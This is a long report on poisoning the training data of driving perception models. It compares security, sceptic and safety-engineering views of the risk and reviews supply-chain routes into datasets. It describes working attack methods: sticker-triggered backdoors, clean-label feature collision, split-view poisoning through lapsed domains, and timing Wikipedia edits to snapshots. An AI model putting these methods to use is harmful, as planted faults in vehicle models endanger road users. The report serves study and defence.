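# Poisoned training datasets, bought or public, and what they do to safety-critical models

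## How driving perception models are trained, and what it means to poison their data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the finished model behaves badly. The attacker acts before the model is trained and does not need access to the developer's computers. Many developers buy some of their data from suppliers or download it from public collections, and someone may have tampered with it before it arrived. The harm depends on what the model is used for. Poisoning can make a film recommender suggest the wrong films, or make a car's perception model miss a pedestrian.

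An automated vehicle depends on a perception model, which turns sensor data into a description of the objects, signs and lanes around it. The sensors are mainly cameras, radar and lidar, which uses lasers to measure the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the work into four steps. First, the sensors record data. Second, software cleans and synchronises the data streams and often merges them. Third, machine-learning models find, classify and track objects. Fourth, the system outputs a list of those objects with their positions, velocities and class labels.

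Planning software works from that list, not from the picture. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner will not brake for them unless another sensor detects them. The other sensors available vary by maker. According to Gupta and Passerone, Tesla relies on 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar, whereas Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. Some newer "end-to-end" systems do without the list and use a single model to turn sensor data into steering and braking, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate steps to inspect.

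### From the street to the vehicle

The public dataset nuScenes shows how an image becomes training material. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy sent two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore on routes chosen for their dense traffic and variety. Each car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Each camera took a picture when the lidar swept across the centre of its view, so that the photograph matched the laser scan. The team then picked out 15 hours of driving and selected from them by hand 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each for the dataset, with a preference for construction sites, ambulances, jaywalkers and other things that might be difficult for an automated car.

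Annotators then labelled two frames per second, drawing a 3D box around each object in any of 23 classes and recording its class, position, size and heading. The average frame contained 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the labelling took about 7,937 hours and cost about $100,000, which works out to some twelve minutes for each of the 40,000 labelled frames. To save money, other projects have software propose the boxes and people correct the bad ones, or use software alone.

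An object detector is a perception model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. During training, it processes the labelled images repeatedly. A formula called the loss measures how far its predictions are from the annotators' labels, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. This process doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if the annotators labelled every lorry as a bus, the loss falls when the model does the same.

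Developers keep some of the data out of training so they can measure how well the trained model performs. The official nuScenes split, described in *ReDrive* (2026), has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Developers use the validation scenes to compare versions of the model during development, and the test scenes to calculate the final score.

For an object detector the usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. The nuScenes version counts a predicted box as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true centre, measured along the ground. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the model found. A detector that reports only what it is sure of gains precision and loses recall, so average precision (AP) takes the area under the curve that plots one against the other. Caesar and colleagues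 calculate AP for ten object classes *c* at four distance limits *d* (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and average the 40 results:

mAP = (1/40) × Σ AP(*c*, *d*)

A higher mAP is better. Each AP value pools many objects, so mAP drops sharply when a detector gets worse in general but barely changes when it fails on only a few objects.

It also matters where the test examples come from. A held-out test set is a part of the dataset that the developer sets aside before training. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), for instance, trained video models on footage from the supplier NATIX and held out about a tenth of the videos for testing. No trip appeared in both the training and test sets, but a fault throughout the supplier's footage would still affect both. An independent test set avoids this problem because it is collected and labelled separately. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann,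 Loercher and colleagues, 2025) generated 105,500 artificial images of German traffic signs and judged their realism against real photographs that another group had gathered years before.

If the developer is satisfied with the score, the model goes into use. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that the developer assumes that a model with good results on the test data will do equally well on everything else.

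### Where outside data comes from

Developers can pay a supplier for finished recordings, such as NATIX's footage from 28 countries, or pay only to have pictures they already hold labelled. Firms such as Scale AI offer this labelling, and Liu and colleagues list nuScenes, PandaSet and several other well-known driving datasets as labelled by such specialists.

Developers can also download a fixed public dataset, which its publisher prepared once and gives to everyone. Liu and colleagues counted 265 driving datasets by early 2024. The table lists those that appear most often in research on driving and on poisoning, along with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of close-cropped pictures of signs.

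| Dataset | Where recorded | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | Camera and lidar data, about 200,000 3D boxes, 8 classes |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities in and around Germany | 25,000 street images with objects outlined pixel by pixel, 30 classes |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere in the US | 100,000 front-camera videos of about 40 seconds |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from cameras, radar and lidar; 1.4 million 3D boxes, 23 classes |
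| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 2,030 segments of 20 seconds from cameras and lidar |
| Argoverse 2 (sensor part) | Six US cities | 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds from cameras and lidar |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,200 hours of driving, 120 of them with full sensor data; software made the 3D labels |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV | 25 countries | 1,727 hours in 306,152 clips from cameras and lidar, about half with radar |
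| GTSRB | Germany | 51,839 images of 43 types of traffic sign |

*Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) still ranks nuScenes, one of the older sets, among the most influential driving datasets. It also found no object classes available for the far larger NVIDIA set, so training an object detector on that set requires labels from elsewhere. Companies use public datasets too. The carmaker Xiaomi used the NVIDIA set, nuPlan and nuScenes, together with recordings from its own fleet, for the driving model in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). nuScenes is free only for non-commercial research, while NVIDIA's data is also available to commercial users, according to the company's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models*.

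Some public datasets list web addresses instead of including recordings. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) covers 36,204 hours of city driving this way. It gives the identifiers of 82,484 YouTube uploads, with the start and end of each usable stretch, and users fetch the videos themselves. People who download KITTI from its publisher expect identical files, but two people who fetch the CROWD videos a year apart may get different footage because uploaders can edit or delete their videos in the meantime. The release also includes boxes drawn by an existing detector, which Alam and colleagues warn against treating as checked labels.

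### Errors and poison

All large datasets contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues show a KITTI frame in which two cars have no box, although the camera and the lidar both captured them clearly, and a third car's box cuts off part of the car. The European Parliament's 2024 text of the AI Act allows for such mistakes, calling for training data to be error-free "to the best extent possible". Sielemann and colleagues note that the 2021 proposal lacked this qualification.

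Mistakes of this kind are data errors, while data poisoning is deliberate. A missing box has the same effect on the weights whether an annotator skipped it or an attacker removed it, but an attacker can choose which labels to corrupt. A hundred wrong labels scattered across the 1.4 million boxes in nuScenes would have little effect, but they could ruin the training data for a rare class if they were all concentrated there. The most common class in nuScenes has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

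Gupta and Passerone put the attacker's problem in mathematical form. The developer intends to train on a clean set *D* but actually trains on *D′* = *D* ∪ Δ, where Δ is the set of examples that the attacker has added, altered or mislabelled. The attacker can include only a limited number of examples in Δ, and wants to make the trained model's loss as large as possible on a chosen range of inputs while keeping *D′* similar enough to *D* to pass the developer's checks. The effect of Δ shows only after training, so *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker searches for the best Δ, and tests each candidate by running the developer's training procedure, or an imitation of it.

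The range of inputs that the attacker targets determines the type of attack. In availability poisoning, which some papers call "indiscriminate" poisoning, the attacker aims to lower the model's accuracy on all or most inputs, if possible until the model is useless. For example, an attacker who randomly swaps the labels of thousands of traffic-sign pictures can produce a model that confuses stop signs, speed limits and no-entry signs wherever they appear.

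In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misread one or a few inputs chosen beforehand. The model might read every stop sign in a city correctly except the one at a certain junction, which it mistakes for a speed limit sign.

A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. In the standard example, from one of the earliest papers on the subject, a classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but classified those with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. To plant such a fault, attackers add the sticker to a small share of the training pictures and change their labels to the class they want the model to output. The model learns to rely on the sticker because it predicts the label during training. Anyone who knows about the trigger can then cause the fault on any stop sign by putting the sticker on it.

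A person inspecting the data can spot changed labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by altering the images or scans and leaving every label correct. Cinà and colleagues explain one such method, feature collision, using dogs and parrots, but it also applies to road signs. The attacker adds faint noise to photographs of speed-limit signs until the model's internal representation of them nearly matches its representation of one particular stop sign. The photographs are still correctly labelled, but training on them makes the model classify that stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The method works only if the developer fine-tunes a ready-trained model by adjusting just its final part. If the developer also retrains the earlier layers, the representations no longer match and the attack fails. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false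 labels, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

The methods available to an outsider depend on how the data reaches the developer. The seller of a finished dataset controls both the images and the labels. A labelling firm returns only labels, so it can mislabel images but cannot add a sticker to a photograph that the developer holds. Someone who posts dashcam videos controls the images but not the labels, which other people add later, so clean-label poisoning is the natural choice.

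The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. It is hard to interpret unless the report says whether the share is of the whole dataset or of one class. *DARTS* (2018) reports that GTSRB has 39,209 training images, or about 900 per type of sign. Ten percent of the whole set is 3,921 images, while ten percent of an average class is about 90, which is less than a quarter of one percent of the whole set.

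NIST observes that availability attacks usually show up in a model's standard test scores because they lower them. The developer loses the money spent on the model but can keep it out of the car. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave the scores almost unchanged. For example, a model with the yellow-sticker fault passes if no stop sign in the test set has a sticker, and it can then reach the road with the fault undetected.

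## Three views of how serious the danger is

People who study poisoned training data disagree about how much a developer should worry. Many security researchers and several governments warn that developers use outside data without checking it and that tampering with it is cheap. Sceptics reply that attackers outside the laboratory rarely have enough access to ruin a model, and have easier ways to do harm. Vehicle safety engineers ask what a failure would do on the road, whatever caused it.

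### Outside data as an open door

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) likens shared datasets, ready-trained models and code libraries to a public well. Developers use these resources because building a dataset from scratch is slow and expensive, and Lohn lists driving datasets among those available for free. Developers seldom check what they download. A publisher can supply each file with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Lohn found that machine-learning libraries generally ignored hashes or relied on a hashing method that had been broken for 15 years.

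Lohn's evidence that attackers would exploit this trust comes from ordinary software. One volunteer took over a code library with two million downloads a week and changed it to steal Bitcoin. In 2016 a student published malicious libraries under names easily confused with those of popular ones, and infected 23 US government accounts. These attacks worked quickly, but someone who poisons a driving dataset must wait for a developer to train on it and has no obvious way to profit. States may be more patient. Lohn cites NotPetya, Russian malware that spread through the software supply chain and caused more costly damage than any earlier cyberattack. Still, Lohn concedes that it is hard to know how serious the risk to machine learning is.

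Most earlier researchers assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could change the data in the first place. They imagined an attacker with little skill or money and no inside knowledge, and assumed that everyone who published or downloaded the data was honest. They concluded that this attacker could have corrupted a small part of either of two huge image datasets for $60, because users downloaded the images from web addresses without checking that the contents were still the same. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, six adopted integrity checks.

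"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no known real attack on a web-scale dataset. One explanation it offers is that researchers had not worked out how an attacker would get corrupted examples into the collection. The ten datasets it studies contain captioned web images and photographs of faces, so it doesn't show that anyone could poison nuScenes or a supplier's recordings.

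In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint warning, *AI Data Security* (2025). They advise organisations not to assume that large web datasets are clean, and call poisoning a viable threat to anyone who uses them. They say users should check the hashes of downloaded data and consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known corruption. Organisations that cannot afford proper checks should avoid web-crawled data for now. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses this advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The agencies' estimates of the cost of an attack match those of Carlini and colleagues, so the guidance adds official backing to their argument but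 little new evidence.

Hershkovitz (2026) goes further in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, and calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". A poisoner may only need to leave corrupted material where developers will collect it, whereas a hacker usually has to break into a protected system and a propagandist has to reach an audience. The attacker spends little, but the defender has to pay for detection, verification and repair.

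Hershkovitz supports this with four cases, none of which involves a driving dataset. Two involve real manipulation. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed its behaviour by talking to it. The Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia, from which developers may collect text for language models. The other two cases are the 2023 research on web-scale datasets and a 2018 study of a medical model for the drug warfarin.

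### A threat found mostly in laboratories

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the sceptics' best-known paper, grew out of a research seminar in July 2022 where people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Academic attackers often use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would change the model's loss, to find the most damaging alteration. The paper argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against the academic attacks a low priority.

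Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which the attacker had used gradients. They also obtained data from a company whose software detects phishing pages, the fake websites that thieves use to collect passwords. In one month the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

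Their explanation is that an attacker chooses the cheapest way to reach a goal, and a defender deals with the most likely threats first. The model is also only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The same reasoning applies to driving, since someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, which is easier than corrupting a dataset and waiting for a carmaker to use it.

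Most of this evidence concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model, not the training data. It shows that attackers prefer simple methods, but gives little indication of how often they poison data. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, still cites their paper on this point.

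Evidence about poisoning itself comes from a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). About 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Of all respondents, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

Data that a company guards may still have come from a public source, so Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how much of their data did. About 30% used no public data, and another 20% used it for less than a tenth of their data. The researchers compared these answers with 16 academic papers on poisoning, in which the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data in 13 papers and more in the other three. But companies tended to use either a lot of public data or none, and fewer than 11% of respondents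 took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker. Their own comparison also overstates the attacker's access, because a company that takes 20% of its data from public sources doesn't expose all of that 20% to any one person. Sceptics can also point out that low test scores usually reveal a wrecked model.

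The survey only partly supports the sceptics. Grosse and colleagues found that the conditions for every type of attack they examined existed in some companies. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapted models that someone else had trained, and those models could already be poisoned. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only public access and that companies' real exposure may be greater. Their figures would not include a supplier who sells corrupted recordings.

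### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems in an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. Asked what had happened, six described data breaches, four described other ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave no answer or one too vague to classify. The researchers counted the other five incidents as attacks on machine learning, two of them poisoning.

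One of the two respondents said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described data labelers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. Two respondents who worked with automated vehicles reported image-recognition errors that had led to dangerous path planning, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

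Many respondents considered poisoning irrelevant to their work. The most common reason, which 14 gave, was that outsiders could not reach their data. Eight doubted that anyone would try. Those who took poisoning seriously most often said it mattered for their application, and three said they had already been exposed to it. Grosse and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study of 28 organisations, in which poisoning was the largest concern.

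A later poll produced a far higher figure. IO, which sells a platform for security and privacy compliance, announced in 2025 that 26% of surveyed organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that 86% felt prepared for data poisoning, but describes no incident.

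| Survey | Respondents | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 AI practitioners, many recruited through online communities | 17.3% reported some circumvention; 1.4% described poisoning |
| IO, 2025 | 3,001 security managers in the US and UK | 26% reported poisoning in the past year |

The two surveys covered different people at different times, and poisoning may have become more common between them. But the number of reported attacks can also fall sharply when people have to describe what happened. In the 2022 survey, the researchers could identify only five of the 24 reported circumventions as attacks on machine learning. IO also has a commercial interest in companies' worries about security. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a quarter of organisations have been attacked, but the 2022 survey is too small and too old to show that attacks are rare today.

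### The safety engineer's view

Safety engineers judge a fault by what the vehicle does as a result. On this view, how serious a corruption is depends on the application. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues apply this view to AI in vehicles in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*. They come from the car-parts maker ZF, Germany's federal office for information security and a testing company. They mention poisoning only as one of several weaknesses of AI systems and take no position on how common it is.

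One group of researchers compared ten uses of AI in vehicles and rated the safety relevance of each, from high for collision avoidance to none for route planning. They then trained a model to recognise German traffic signs. They consider its safety relevance low if it only displays signs to the driver. The same model, with the same training data and any poison it contains, might fall under ASIL A if another system uses its output to control the car's speed. ASIL A is the lowest of the four risk grades in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262.

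Their audit also applies the same rule to accidents and attacks, requiring a model to stay within an allowed error in the worst case, whether that is heavy rain or a deliberate attack. They tested the sign model with simulated rain and with digitally altered images, and it failed both tests. An engineer who follows this rule can decide how reliable the brakes must be without knowing whether an attacker exists.

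The weakness of this approach is that an attacker can choose the conditions under which the model fails. Engineers can simulate rain because they know what it looks like, but they cannot test for a trigger they don't know about. A hazard rating measures how much harm a fault could do, but engineers can't use it to determine whether the model has one.

### Where the views meet and where they part

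The three views are more compatible than their titles suggest. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" and "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". An attacker can buy a lapsed web domain for little money and without computing gradients, so attackers who choose the cheapest method may choose some forms of poisoning. The labellers who sabotaged their own work from inside a partner company also used a very simple method.

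Those who warn about open data also accept that the danger depends on the application. Lohn proposes that governments treat driving datasets as off-limits for attack, because weakening driving systems mainly endangers civilians. All sides can agree that the shortage of recorded attacks proves little about backdoors, which may cause no incident until someone uses the trigger. The shortage is better evidence that few models have been ruined, although a developer may mistake sabotage for ordinary data errors.

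The remaining disagreements concern five questions. One is whether an outsider can get corrupted examples into the data that a developer of driving systems buys or downloads. Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could do this to collections of web images, but most of the companies that Grosse and colleagues surveyed kept outsiders away from their training data. Neither group examined recordings that a supplier sells as a finished product.

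Access to a dataset matters only if the attacker can corrupt enough of it. Carlini and colleagues note that modern models tolerate large numbers of random label errors, but that a tiny amount of carefully chosen poison can cause a specific fault. An outsider might therefore be able to plant a backdoor without being able to corrupt nearly enough data to make the model useless.

The sceptics rely on testing to stop a bad model before anyone uses it, but Hershkovitz worries about poison that stays dormant until a crisis or a particular signal. Whether testing catches poison depends largely on the test data. Alagarswamy and colleagues accepted their training and test sets as independent because the two did not overlap, even though both came from the same traffic-sign collection and would share any fault that ran through it.

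One dispute is over how much checking is worth paying for. The agencies recommend verifying all outside data as far as possible, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues expect developers to ignore attacks that are unlikely to happen. There are few figures to settle this. Only three of the 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed gave any cost in money.

Finally, severity depends on what the vehicle does with the model's output and whether a driver or another sensor can correct a mistake in time.

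## Can corrupted data get into datasets that are bought or downloaded?

An outsider can get corrupted examples into some public datasets for very little money. Most driving datasets are harder for outsiders to corrupt, because their publishers distribute finished files that the public cannot edit. The people best placed to corrupt those files are those who record, label, store or repackage the data. The few first-hand accounts of sabotage concern labellers and raters.

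### Web addresses that change hands

Storage costs, privacy or copyright often prevent publishers of very large image collections from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions. Users then download the pictures from the original websites. The list stays the same, but the owner of a website can replace a picture at any time. Carlini and colleagues use the name "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the publisher and the later user see different pictures at the same address.

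An attacker can change the images at the addresses listed in a dataset without breaking into a website. People rent domain names for a limited period, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the domain and choose what appears at its old addresses. The new owner cannot change the captions, which are in the publisher's list, but can choose domains that hosted pictures with useful captions. To make a model mistake a particular photograph for an apple, for instance, the attacker would rent domains that used to host pictures with "apple" in the caption and put the photograph at each picture's old address.

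Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar. The table gives their results for five of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

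| Dataset | Published | Images | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 in total | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

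An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for $60 a year. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, researchers made a model misclassify six of ten chosen photographs by replacing only 1,000 images per target.

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had lapsed by then.

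The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed hands. To find out how many people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. Search engines and other programs also visit old addresses, so the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The researchers returned an error message in place of each picture, so nobody received corrupted data.

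The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They considered a domain suspicious if both its pictures and its owner had changed since the dataset came out. They found one such domain in CC-3M by comparing how similar the old and new pictures looked, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

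This search makes it unlikely that either dataset had suffered a large attack by then, but it could have missed a small one. For CC-3M, the researchers examined only domains with more than ten images. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed picture, mostly for innocent reasons, and the researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

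Other public datasets come from websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and instead offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But if a malicious edit is on the page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning poisoning".

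The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. English Wikipedia makes a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month and publishes its progress live. Several copying programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed each time. The copying time *t* of an article is therefore roughly

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*₀′)

where *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot, *t*₀′ is the start of the previous one, and *t*′ is the time at which the program copied the article on that earlier occasion. If it reached the article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will probably do so about nine hours into the next. Wikipedia doesn't publish *t*′, but the researchers could estimate it by checking which edits had made it into the earlier snapshot and which had come too late.

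Most of the researchers' predictions of when an article would be copied into a snapshot were right to within about half an hour. An attacker would have to edit early enough to allow for that error, and then hope that no volunteer noticed before the program copied the article. The researchers calculated from 18 months of Wikipedia's records that 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Among the smaller Wikipedias in other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

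Carlini and colleagues calculated these rates rather than testing them, because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. They expect that editing limits and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

### Partial repairs

Eight of the ten image datasets now come with a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each picture. Two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes before the study, and the maintainers of the other six added them after the researchers' warning. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. When switched on, the option discards every picture that has changed, which protects the user from split-view poisoning.

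Rejecting pictures that don't match their original hashes makes the dataset much smaller. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded most of the online pictures that didn't match, which changes the hash even when the picture looks the same. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

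Even where hashes exist, many people don't use them. The researchers examined the six most popular download programs for each of two datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, and found that only one program per dataset could check the hashes. Three more large datasets released after the first version of the study also lacked hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that moderators' corrections could be added. They estimated that moderators would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

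When Carlini and colleagues submitted the study to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where publishers have left out standard protection. The researchers replied that publishers had left it out of every large dataset of the past decade. The attack is easy to stop, so its success against a driving dataset depends on how the data reaches users and whether they check it.

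### Driving datasets and their copies

Neither method works directly on nuScenes, KITTI or most other driving datasets, because their publishers do not list other people's web pages or accept edits from the public.

CROWD, the collection of city driving videos on YouTube, most resembles the web-image datasets because users download the videos themselves. But an attacker can't claim the address of a deleted YouTube video as they could a lapsed domain. They would have to be one of the uploaders or take over an uploader's account. Anyone can also upload new dashcam footage and hope that a similar project selects it in the future.

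Web images can also affect a vehicle indirectly, through a pretrained model. If that model was trained on images from a list of web addresses, a developer who adapts it takes on the risk of split-view poisoning, even if the developer never downloads the list.

An attacker who wants to alter a fixed file needs access to a place where it is stored. The publisher's staff have that access, and so does an intruder who steals their passwords. Someone who hosts a mirror, a second copy on another website, can change that copy without touching the original. Mirrors may also be vulnerable to the domain attack. If a university group lets its mirror's domain lapse, the next owner can offer an altered dataset at an address that still appears in old tutorials and download scripts.

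People also make derived copies of a dataset by converting it to another format, selecting part of it or correcting its labels. The *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), from the computer-vision tools company Roboflow, is a relabelled version of a public driving dataset from the online school Udacity. It has 97,942 labels on 15,000 images, and Roboflow offers it in several file formats under a licence that lets others reuse it freely.

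Roboflow made this copy to repair the original, but a malicious company could release a tampered dataset and call it corrected. Users could not detect the tampering by comparing the label files with the originals, because a corrected version is expected to differ. They would have to check the labels against the pictures. Corruption can also spread from a dataset to others derived from it. Carlini and colleagues found that few people download the largest image collections whole, and that many use smaller sets drawn from them.

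All of these routes are plausible, but there seems to be no public record of anyone using one to poison a driving dataset.

### Suppliers, subcontractors and labellers

Developers who buy data often depend on people they have never met. A carmaker might order labelled recordings from a supplier, which pays another firm to do the labelling. That firm recruits hundreds of people to draw boxes around the objects in the recordings. An attacker can corrupt the data by working at any of these stages or by breaking in from outside.

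In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attack began with LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP added code to it that collected passwords and access keys from computers where it was installed. The LiteLLM project removed the malicious versions within hours, but the attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor.

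An extortion gang, Lapsus$, later claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the claimed data as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the intruders may have accessed datasets belonging to Mercor's customers.

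Mercor (2026) published its own findings on the theft in June. The company said it had nearly five million experts on its books and that the theft had exposed sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of them. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own systems.

Meta had paused its work with Mercor by early April, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause in a news extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship. This seems to contradict Mercor's statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not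 count Meta as a frontier lab.

Neither Mercor nor the press reports describe any change to training data. The case is evidence of theft, but it also shows how an outsider could gain the access needed to tamper with data. Hartman cites the security firm Wiz's finding that TeamPCP typically began listing a victim's cloud databases and storage within 24 hours of confirming that stolen keys worked. An intruder whose key also allows changes could replace files there, and a supplier that searches only for signs of copying might not notice.

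Lapsus$ had little reason to do so, since it makes money by threatening to publish what it steals. But a state that wanted to weaken a rival's vehicles could use the same kind of stolen key.

Labellers can corrupt a dataset without stolen keys because changing the data is their job. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. OpenAI relies on such people to judge and improve its chatbot's answers, and more than 10,000 worked on these projects, according to one internal document. They were forbidden to use AI. Two of the three contractors said people had been fired for breaking this rule, and another contractor who had used AI showed Cox what appeared to be a dismissal letter.

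Some contractors review the work of others, and their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished suspiciously fast. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

The contractor with the dismissal letter described needing "a little boost" in joyless work. Such shortcuts can damage a dataset even though they are meant to save effort, not to poison the data. In driving data, a tired labeller who accepts every box that software proposes also accepts its errors. If the software tends to miss pedestrians at dusk, the labels will omit them too, and the customer will have paid for a human check that wasn't done.

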